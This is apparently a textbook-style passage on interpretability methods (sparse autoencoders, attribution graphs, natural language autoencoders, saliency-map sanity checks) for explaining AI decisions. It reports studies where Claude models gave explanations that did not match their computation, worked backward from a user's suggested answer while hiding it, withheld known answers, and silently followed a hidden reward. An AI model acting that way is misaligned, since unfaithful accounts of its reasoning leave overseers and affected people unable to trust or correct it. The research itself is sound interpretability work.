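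A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. It gives each feature a strength fᵢ, which is usually zero, and uses the features' directions dᵢ to rebuild the activations:

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The standard version also adds a learned constant. Training minimises the loss

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding and the second penalises the use of features, with λ setting the balance. Each direction has a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could make the second term tiny by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

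Suppose h = (3, 4), and the list contains d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild h perfectly as 3d₁ + 4d₂, with a penalty of 7λ, or as 5d₃, with a penalty of 5λ. Training will favour the second, which uses a single feature. The penalty also makes the rebuilt activations slightly too small. If λ is 0.1, the loss is lowest when the strength of d₃ is 4.95 instead of 5.

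Researchers label the autoencoder's features by reading the texts that activate each one most. This is the same kind of evidence as an activation visualisation and can mislead in the same way. Researchers can then test a label by steering. Researchers writing on Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its work, describe features that respond to parts of faces drawn in text characters. Steering with some of these features while Claude was drawing turned frowns into smiles. Features differ in how well they steer a model, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict which ones will work.

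### Attribution graphs

A list of active features does not show how one leads to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the *attribution graph*, a diagram of the steps from a prompt to one output token.

A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and layers that process each token separately. The researchers train a *cross-layer transcoder* to imitate the second kind. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has a loss that combines an error term with a penalty for using features. An autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives, but the transcoder predicts what the model's layers will compute from them, so its features can stand in for part of the computation. The version for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

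This substitute is imperfect. In a smaller 18-layer model, it chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. For any one prompt, the researchers therefore add the missing differences back as *error nodes*. These make the output match exactly, but nobody can interpret them. The researchers also fix the attention weights at the values from the original run. Each arrow from a source s to a target t then has a simple value:

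A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

Here a(s) is the source's activation and w(s → t) is the strength of its connection to the target. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input. In the loan scorer, for the applicant with no income and a debt of 0.6, the arrow from h1 to the score is 1 × (−1) = −1, and the arrow from h2 is 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.3. Adding the constant 1 gives the score of −0.3. The shortfall (h1) was the larger reason for the refusal.

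Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A program removes the least influential parts, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the amount of behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers then group related features by hand.

The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) tested such hypotheses by changing features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. Haiku completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin".

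If that was right, replacing Texas with another state should change the answer. The researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Haiku's answer changed to "Sacramento". When they suppressed the Dallas features instead, it output other state capitals. The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step route.

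A model can compute an intermediate result or go straight to the answer, and the balance between these two routes can vary from question to question. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) patched activations in problems where a model appeared to take the first route and in others where it appeared to take the second, and the effects clearly differed.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

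The attribution graph showed a different method. One group of features estimated the size of the sum, leading to a feature for "near 92". Another group handled only the last digits, like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, a total near 92 and a final 5 give 95. The researchers found no sign of carrying a 1.

The interventions largely supported this account. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku confidently answered 98. Only the last digit was wrong, as one would expect if the two groups work separately. The 8 is what the table would give for 9 plus 9, but the same reasoning doesn't explain what happened when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9. Haiku then answered 91, whereas 6 plus 6 would give a final 2.

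The same table features were active in texts that contained no sums. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began publication in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Someone looking only at the texts that activate the 6 plus 9 feature might have struggled to connect a journal citation with an arithmetic problem.

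Haiku's false account was probably not an attempt to deceive. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learns to add through a separate process. Its explanation therefore need not match its method. The error is harmless here, but someone who asks a model why it rejected a job application could get an equally fluent description of a procedure the model did not follow.

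Tracing can also reveal that a hint influenced an answer when the chain of thought does not disclose it. The researchers asked Haiku to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and told it that the user had got 4. Haiku could not calculate the cosine, but it wrote down 0.8 as if it had. The graph showed that the 0.8 came from dividing the user's 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8, and when the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the written reasoning changed to reach the new one. When the problem instead required the square root of 64, Haiku did the real calculation and gave the right answer whatever the user suggested.

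Lindsey and colleagues told Haiku about a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check for. Haiku suggested visual disturbances. The prompt did not mention pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it were active and led to the suggestion. When the researchers suppressed those features, Haiku instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, a sign of the gallbladder and bile-duct problems that the graph had shown as the alternative diagnosis. A doctor could do more with this account than with a heatmap, because it identifies the suspected disease as well as the words that pointed to it.

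These successes were selected. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Someone contesting a particular decision needs an explanation for the prompt that produced it, whether or not the method works on that prompt.

One major cause of failure is that the graphs take the attention weights as given. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, offering 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph showed that Haiku answered "B" because of features on the B option, but it left out the interesting part, which was how the model selected that option.

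### Withholding an answer or not knowing it

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) studied this kind of selection in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers wrote 129 questions with two possible answers each, and Haiku got all of them right. When they preceded each question with a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1% (62 of 129).

Haiku got about half of the second set of answers right, as it would by guessing, but its perfect score on the plain questions makes ignorance unlikely. The harmful statement might have changed which answer the network computed as correct, or the network might have computed the right answer and failed to give it. The outputs would be the same in either case, so they can't show which happened.

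The researchers had already found features that were active on the correct answer in multiple-choice questions. These features were weaker when the harmful statement was present, but in 93% of cases they were still more active on the correct answer than on the wrong one. So in most runs, the network still contained information about which answer was correct.

They next looked at the attention heads that select an answer. An attention head compares a *query*, computed at the current token, with a *key*, computed at each earlier token, and copies most information from the tokens whose keys match best. These heads attended mainly to the right answer without the harmful statement, but often to the wrong one with it. This ruled out the possibility that the heads selected the right answer and a later layer reversed the selection.

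A feature that the researchers call "refuse and redirect" is active on ordinary text when Claude detects a harmful request and offers a safer alternative. When this feature was part of the query and a feature for harmful content was part of the key, the match became worse. The effect was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the right answer normally gets an attention score of 3 and the wrong answer gets 1. If the harm signal subtracts 2.5 from the right answer's score, that score falls to 0.5 and the head selects the wrong answer. Removing the refusal feature removes the subtraction, so the score returns to 3 and the head selects the right answer again.

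When the researchers suppressed that feature, accuracy rose to 93%, or 120 of the 129 questions. This is the strongest evidence that Haiku had been withholding answers. The researchers made the same change for every question, whichever answer was correct, so the change could not have supplied the answers, and a network that lacked them would have stayed near 50%.

"Withholding" here doesn't necessarily imply a plan to deceive. If Haiku had consistently picked the answer it had marked as wrong, it would have scored close to zero. Its score was near one half, which fits the researchers' finding that the competing signals left both answers with similar amounts of attention.

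Anthropic asks readers to treat the results as preliminary, and parts of the mechanism remain unclear. If features for harm lower attention to the right answer, suppressing them in that answer should also raise accuracy, but it did not do so consistently. Making the wrong answer look more harmful did raise accuracy, to 81%. Anthropic suggests that the model may spread its assessment of harm over many features and layers, so suppressing one feature is not enough.

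### Turning activations into text

All these methods produce results that take an expert hours to interpret. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate activations directly into English. A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The first, the *verbaliser*, receives an activation h, the list of numbers at one token in one layer, and writes a short text z. The second, the *reconstructor*, receives only the text and tries to rebuild the original numbers. Training minimises the average squared error:

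L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

R(z) is the reconstructor's output, and E is the average over many activations and texts. The reconstructor learns by comparing its outputs with the true activations. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with higher rewards for texts that lead to more accurate reconstructions. The reasoning is that if another model can recover the activation from a text, the text must contain much of the activation's information.

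The researchers report accuracy as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always gave the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so their reconstructions left out 20% to 40% of the variation.

The loss doesn't require the text to be readable, so the two models could develop a private code. In some early runs, the texts did turn into gibberish while the score rose. The researchers therefore first trained both models on texts written by Claude Opus 4.5. They had given it short passages and asked it to imagine a language model's internal processing as it read them, and to describe what that model would use to predict the next words. This first stage alone gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, though the researchers acknowledge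 that it introduces unknown biases. Later they checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the finished texts, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carried most of the information.

Anthropic used the method to investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one case, the generated texts described the user as a native Russian speaker long before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the texts persistently referred to the language of the coming reply and rarely to other foreign languages.

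This pattern led the researchers to suspect that the training data included foreign-language conversations in which someone had translated the user's message into English but left the reply in the original language. A model trained on these conversations would learn to look for signs of the user's "real" language. The researchers searched the data and found such examples. This evidence supports the explanation independently of the generated texts, though they do not report retraining the model without the faulty examples to see whether the problem disappeared.

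The researchers edited the texts to test whether what they describe affects the output. They asked Opus 4.6 to continue a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues had found that, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for "rabbit" were active at the line break of the same couplet, before the model had written any of the second line. The verbaliser's text for Opus 4.6 at that point also mentioned a rabbit.

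Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in this text, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited texts into two activations, and the researchers used the difference between them, Δ, to steer the model at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines made little sense. A more direct test replaced the activation at the line break with the reconstruction of the edited text. This worked consistently in Haiku 3.5 but did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. The plan in Opus 4.6 may be spread over several tokens, or it may act mostly in a different layer.

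The steering might also have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely, since the edited text contained it. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers edited the verbaliser's text so that even numbers brought a penalty, odd answers became much more common, and the effect was larger than that of steering in a random direction. The edit did not ask for an odd number, so it seems to have changed how the model represented the reward. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

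These texts work best as a source of hypotheses, partly because they can contain invented details. In another test, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The verbaliser's texts suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator. An attribution graph supported this. Features for a number ending in 91 were already active while the model read the question, and they outweighed the calculator's result. The graph also showed how one internal state led to another, which the texts did not.

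The method in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) is also limited by the computation it needs. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, so the researchers find it impractical to cover every token of a conversation longer than about ten thousand tokens. The paper also rules out using the method for large-scale monitoring during training.

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew, Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced a less resource-intensive method, the *Jacobian lens*, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens estimates the average effect, over a thousand prompts, of a small change to an activation on the words a model produces now and later. For any new activation, this gives a ranked list of the words that activation tends to promote. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included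 "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The basic version of the lens can find only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network.

Researchers can also use the lens to intervene in the network. In an experiment described in Hugging Face's *J-Space*, they altered Claude's representation of Spanish. Claude's answer to one question changed to "Victor Hugo", a French author, but Claude still continued a passage in good Spanish. The model apparently used separate representations of the language for answering the question and for writing. According to an outside assessment, *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, the lens is likely to be useful mainly for generating hypotheses and to produce many false positives.

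## Do explanations depend on what the network computed?

False positives, such as those reviewers expect from the Jacobian lens, are hard to recognise because nobody has the correct explanation of a large network to compare them with. Researchers can at least test whether a method's explanations change with what the network has learned. Explanations that stay the same regardless cannot show why the network made its decision.

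Even on the loan scorer, the plain gradient did not change when reversing the weights turned an approval into a refusal. The integrated-gradients attribution for income did change, from +1 to −1. But many heatmaps show only the size of each attribution, so they would look the same for both decisions.

### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this requirement into two tests for image classifiers. In the *model randomisation test*, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and compared each new heatmap with the original. In the *data randomisation test*, they shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 7 might be labelled 2. They trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of these labels, though it could only guess on new images. They then compared its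 heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

*Guided backpropagation* failed most clearly. It calculates a gradient but discards negative values at each unit on the way back through the network. Its maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers scrambled. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed. The altered gradient calculation seems to cause these failures, because *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that left gradients unmodified produced different maps when the weights were randomized.

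The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, though Grad-CAM's result depended on the measure used to compare maps. By one measure of visual similarity, its maps for a large photo classifier changed about as little as those of the two methods that failed.

Integrated gradients had mixed results. After Adebayo and colleagues scrambled several blocks of layers, the map for one photograph still showed the outline of a bird, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their attributions stayed similar. When they took the signs of the attributions into account, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they scrambled the top layers.

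The outline remains because integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by its distance from the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets 0, while a bright one can get a large value even if its gradient is random. For a white digit on a black background, every network's map therefore highlights only the digit.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model. Some of the heatmaps looked strikingly similar to that output. Someone who sees the bird's outline in a heatmap may conclude that the network recognised the bird, even though the outline came from the photograph.

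### Objections to the tests

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, agree that an explanation should change when the model does, but they object to ranking explanation methods by how much their maps change. Guided backpropagation did worse than three gradient-based methods on the randomisation test, but better than all three when the researchers blurred the highest-rated parts of 1,000 photographs and measured how far the network's confidence fell.

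Noise is one reason for the conflict. A map of random dots generated anew each time has nothing in common with the previous one, so it scores very well on the randomisation test despite containing no information. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which gives gradient-based methods an unfair advantage on this test.

Scrambling only the top layers also leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of smooth water, no later layer can respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the water dark before and after. Strongly active units also tend to remain influential. Suppose two units have activations of 10 and 1, and the next layer gives each a random weight from the same bell curve centred on zero. If the stronger unit's contribution is positive, the chance that the weaker unit's contribution exceeds it is

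(1/π) × arctan(1/10) ≈ 3%

Some networks also have *skip connections*, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one layer of such a network, its scores for 1,000 classes stayed correlated with the original scores, so a faithful explanation should also stay similar. They recommend using the randomisation test only to decide whether a method responds to the model at all.

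Guided backpropagation's maps still did not change when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled every layer, which left no trained detectors. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) suggests that the choice of task may explain this. Given images that each contained a digit and a shape, one network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both highlighted whichever object determined the answer, and both produced a different map for a random network than for a trained one.

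This comparison is more useful to someone contesting a decision, who wants to know which evidence a working network used. A random network is easy to distinguish from a working one. But a method that usually responds to the weights can give identical maps for two networks that make opposite decisions, as the loan scorer's gradients show.

### Removing what the map highlights

Binder and colleagues' blurring test measures faithfulness on a single trained network. If a map correctly shows which regions matter, removing the brightest ones first should quickly reduce the network's confidence. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) found in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* that the result depends on how the regions are removed.

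The researchers applied seven heatmap methods to a network that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The network splits each image into patches and combines them using attention. The researchers painted patches black, white or the darkest shade in the scan, or prevented the network from attending to them. The scores below summarise the network's confidence as patches disappear, so lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with attention weights from all layers.

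| Order in which patches disappear | Painted black | Hidden from attention |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

HiResCAM looked slightly worse than a random order when patches of the scan were covered in black, but clearly better than random when the network was instead kept from attending to them. Poolpol and colleagues think black patches make a scan so unlike real ones that the network's confidence collapses whichever patches are covered. They prefer hiding patches from attention, which separates the methods better.

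Grad-CAM beat HiResCAM under all four kinds of removal. But in the experiment by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, Grad-CAM highlighted a strip of the image that the classifier could not use, a mistake HiResCAM avoided. The networks differed in design, so the results do not contradict each other, but neither test can establish which method is better in general.

Poolpol and colleagues also checked whether a map depends on the diagnosis it is supposed to explain. They averaged each method's maps over all three diagnoses, ignoring signs. Grad-CAM's score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from random, so its maps had contained information specific to one diagnosis. The score for another method, GMAR, barely changed, from 0.445 to 0.444, so its maps apparently contain little information about why the network chose one diagnosis over another. These rankings may not hold for stronger models, since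 this one classified only 57% of the test scans correctly.

### Highlighting the tumour

A doctor might judge a heatmap more simply, by whether it highlights the tumour. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) tested whether maps that highlight tumours better are also more faithful. The researchers used 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients, on which radiologists had outlined the tumours. They trained one network normally and another with an extra reward for consistent Grad-CAM maps, so that, for example, flipping a scan would also flip its map.

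| | Normal training | With the extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with the brightest point inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of highlighting inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Restoring the brightest pixels first (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Removing the brightest pixels first (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removing whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The maps moved closer to the tumours, but of the three measures of faithfulness, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The position of the highlighting shows how well a map agrees with a radiologist, but the network may have used other evidence. Earlier researchers had predicted the tumour types in this collection from information outside the tumours. If a network does the same, a faithful map should highlight those areas.

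Both networks classified more than 94% of pituitary tumours correctly, although the map's brightest point was inside the tumour in less than 13% of those scans. The networks may have relied on something other than the tumour, but Akter and colleagues do not conclude that they did. The maps could also be wrong, and the position of the brightest point is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

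### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Two lenders' models might agree about nearly every applicant even though one relies on income and the other on postcode. Researchers call a group of models with similar predictions a *Rashomon set*. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* that explanations should reveal such differences between the models in a set. Many evaluation methods instead compare each explanation with a fixed "correct" one, such as a tumour outline, so they reward models for having the same explanation even when they rely on different information.

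Different methods can also disagree about a single model. Rawal and colleagues applied four to one prediction that a patient had diabetes:

- The plain gradient ranked a measure of family history highest.
- SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value, ranked glucose highest and counted body mass index (BMI) against the diagnosis.
- LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs near one input, counted glucose and BMI in favour and insulin against.
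- Integrated gradients counted glucose and BMI in favour and blood pressure against.

A patient who received only one of these explanations would not know that the others existed. To compare them without assuming a correct answer, Rawal and colleagues propose a score called AXE:

1. Take the features that an explanation ranks highest for one person.
2. Find the people in the data who are most similar to that person on those features alone.
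3. Predict the model's decision for the person from its decisions about those people, and check the prediction.

If the predictions are usually right, the explanations score highly. AXE uses only real people's data, which avoids the problem with black patches. But a feature can predict a decision without causing it. If postcode closely tracks income in a lender's records, an explanation based on postcode could score well even if the model doesn't use postcode.

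Changing only the postcode would expose that mistake, but it might create an applicant unlike any in the records. Each kind of test therefore has a weakness that the other avoids. People can also build models to mislead explanation methods. Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on ten such models, and it scored the correct explanation highest for all of them.

### A theorem about attributions

Better testing cannot remove every limit. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that some popular methods can do no better than guessing on certain questions about a model's behaviour. The theorem has two assumptions:

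- The method is complete, so its attributions add up to the change in score from the baseline, and it is also linear. Linearity means that if a model's score is the sum of two functions, its attributions are the sums of theirs. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.
- The models under consideration are flexible enough that their behaviour near one input says little about their behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks easily satisfy this.

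To see why this causes trouble, take three rules for scoring income, an applicant with income 2, and a baseline of 0.

| How the score depends on income | Score at 0 | At 1 | At 2 | At 2.5 | Attribution at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises until income 1, then stays level | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Stays level until income 1, then rises | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | +1 |
| Rises until income 1, then falls | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | +1 |

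The applicant asks whether earning slightly more would raise the score. It would make no difference under the first rule, raise the score under the second, and lower it under the third. The attribution is +1 in all three cases, because completeness requires it to equal the change in score from the baseline to the applicant, which is always +1.

With several inputs, completeness fixes only the total of the attributions, but linearity prevents a method from revealing the answer through how it divides that total. Subtracting the second rule in the table from the third gives a function of income that equals 0 at both income 0 and income 2, so integrated gradients gives income an attribution of 0 for this function. Adding the function to any network's score therefore leaves all the applicant's attributions unchanged, but it reduces the effect of extra income by 2 per unit, which can turn a benefit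 into a penalty.

Suppose someone tries to answer the applicant's question from the attributions alone. The attributions are the same for a network where the answer is "yes" and one where it is "no", so the person must say "yes" with the same probability, q, for both. They are right with probability q about the first network and 1 − q about the second. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would for someone who guessed without looking at the attributions.

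Running the model answers the question easily. At income 2.5, the three rules give scores of 1, 1.5 and 0.5, so one extra query to each reveals the difference. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a precise question and then evaluating the model on inputs that would answer it. This requires only black-box access. Broader questions take more queries, which can still miss a narrow range of incomes where the decision changes.

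The theorem shows that these methods can fail, but not that they fail on a typical network. It does not cover linear models, in which an input has the same effect everywhere. In a linear model, an attribution of +1 for an income 2 units above the baseline means that each unit adds 0.5. For more flexible models, complete and linear methods can fail even on questions about vanishingly small changes. For example, the three rules in the table have the same attribution at income 2, but their slopes there are 0, +1 and −1. The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, which gives these slopes directly, or to Grad-CAM, because neither is complete. Both still have the other problems described above. The theorem also does not affect the use of heatmaps to find features that may influence a decision, such as the tag in the horse photographs, which researchers then test in other ways.

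### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Researchers can test newer methods in the same way as heatmaps. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on those of copies with random weights. A separate language model described what activated each feature, then used the description to predict which examples would activate it. In the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones.

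A random network turns each token into an arbitrary but consistent pattern, so an autoencoder can find a feature for a rare word even though the network has learned nothing about it. When Heap and colleagues gave each token new random numbers every time it appeared, the scores fell to nearly chance.

The features themselves did differ. Those from random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, while those from later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range, as would be expected if they represented more abstract ideas. Heap and colleagues conclude that the usual scores do not reflect this difference. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing of value in trained networks.

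In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Each design reproduced 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders mostly found the common features. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well using features other than the ones that produced them.

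The researchers then trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping each feature's direction close to a random starting point. On a test of how well descriptions predicted their features' activity, these restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 and normal ones scored 0.90. On a test of interventions, the restricted ones scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72.

The intervention test matters most here because researchers who trace causes rely on interventions to confirm their explanations. It replaces some of the features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". After a perfect edit, the model's answers place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. Success apparently does not prove that the network normally uses the edited features, because the test uses a program trained to choose which features to swap. With tens of thousands available, some combination may work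 even if each feature's direction is nearly arbitrary.

The restricted directions could still tilt, though, until their cosine similarity to the random starting point was 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction of length 1 could have a learned component of up to 0.6. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the intervention score was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for normal training. Learning the directions did help, but by much less than a comparison with zero would suggest.

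*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats such results as a general statistical problem. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis that did not correct for making many comparisons found apparent brain activity. The paper argues that researchers should treat explanations of networks as statistical estimates and test them against alternatives, including the possibility that the same analysis would find something in a random network.

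### When several mechanisms fit

Even a network that has learned its task may not have a single correct explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. They found that different parts of a network could reproduce the same behaviour and that different algorithms could match the same internal activity.

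Suppose, for example, that a network flags a joint loan application when exactly one of the two applicants has signed. One hidden unit is 1 if anyone has signed, and another is 1 if both have signed. The output is the first minus the second.

| Signatures | Anyone signed | Both signed | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

One researcher says the network checks two logical conditions. Another says it counts signatures and flags a count of 1, because the hidden units always add up to the number of signatures. If they change the "both signed" unit from 1 to 0 in the last row, the output becomes 1. Both researchers predict this, the first because the second condition is now false and the other because the count is now 1.

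The only state that could distinguish between the two accounts has "anyone signed" at 0 and "both signed" at 1. In that state, the network outputs −1, which contradicts the counting account. But no real application produces that state, so we may learn little from this result about how the network handles real applications.

Either account is good enough for a person contesting a flag, since both correctly imply that the missing signature was responsible. Méloux and colleagues similarly suggest that an explanation might not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. The difference between the accounts becomes a problem when someone extends them to new cases. If the lender adds a third applicant and only two of the three sign, "flag if anyone but not everyone has signed" flags the application, but "flag a count of 1" does not.

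### False details in generated explanations

Another difficulty is that the texts natural language autoencoders produce can contain invented details. This is unsurprising, because training rewards a text for helping another model rebuild the activation and does not check whether each statement is true.

Suppose an activation represents only that a user probably speaks Russian, but the text describes "a Russian engineer in Moscow". The reconstructor can learn to ignore "engineer", so including this false detail doesn't lower the score. It may even use "Moscow" as further evidence that the user speaks Russian, which would raise the score even though that detail is also false. Deleting each detail and rebuilding the activation would show that "engineer" is irrelevant, but not that "Moscow" is false.

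Readers can check some details of an explanation against the conversation. If an explanation mentions Moscow and the user never did, either the explanation is wrong or the model under study mistakenly represented the user as being from Moscow. Statements about the model's plans are harder to check because the conversation contains nothing to compare them with.

### What interventions and agreement add

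Researchers who trace causes can reply that they predict what an intervention will do and then check, rather than relying on plausible descriptions. A successful prediction is stronger evidence when it is more specific. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas features with California ones, the answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". This is strong evidence because many kinds of damage to a network would prevent the answer "Austin", but few would produce the capital of the intended state.

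Controls can rule out some of the remaining alternatives. In the experiment with odd and even numbers, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that steering with their edited text had a larger effect than steering in a random direction. Korznikov and colleagues' results suggest that one random direction is sometimes too weak a control. If a program has searched thousands of features for a combination that works, the control should search just as many random ones.

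Agreement between methods helps when they are unlikely to make the same mistake. When Claude Opus 4.6 ignored a rigged calculator, the generated texts suggested that the model already had the answer, and an attribution graph supported this using a different method. By contrast, Grad-CAM and six related methods all highlighted the strip that Taimeskhanov and colleagues' classifier could not use, but their agreement added little because they work in similar ways.

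The four explanations of the diabetes prediction disagree, but that doesn't necessarily make any of them wrong, because the plain gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, while integrated gradients measures a difference from a baseline. The most direct way to check whether a lower BMI would have changed the patient's prediction is to lower the BMI and run the network again.

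## Do heatmaps help people predict or correct AI decisions?

Most people who receive a heatmap cannot rerun the network, so they have to judge the decision from the picture. Even a faithful heatmap is useful only if people who see it do better at some task than people who don't.

Researchers usually test this with one of two tasks. In a prediction task, people study explanations and guess what the AI will do. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), for example, participants saw graphs overlaid with heatmaps and guessed which of two labels an AI would give each graph. In a correction task, people receive advice from an AI that is sometimes wrong, and researchers count how often participants reject the wrong advice.

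Average accuracy is a poor measure of how well people correct an AI, because it can rise even when they catch fewer of the AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI gives the right answer on 80 of 100 scans, and doctors must choose between two diagnoses. Without heatmaps, they accept 72 of the 80 right answers and reject 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so they diagnose 82 patients correctly. With heatmaps, they trust the AI more. They accept 78 right answers but reject only 6 wrong ones, so they diagnose 84 correctly.

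### Predicting the network's answers

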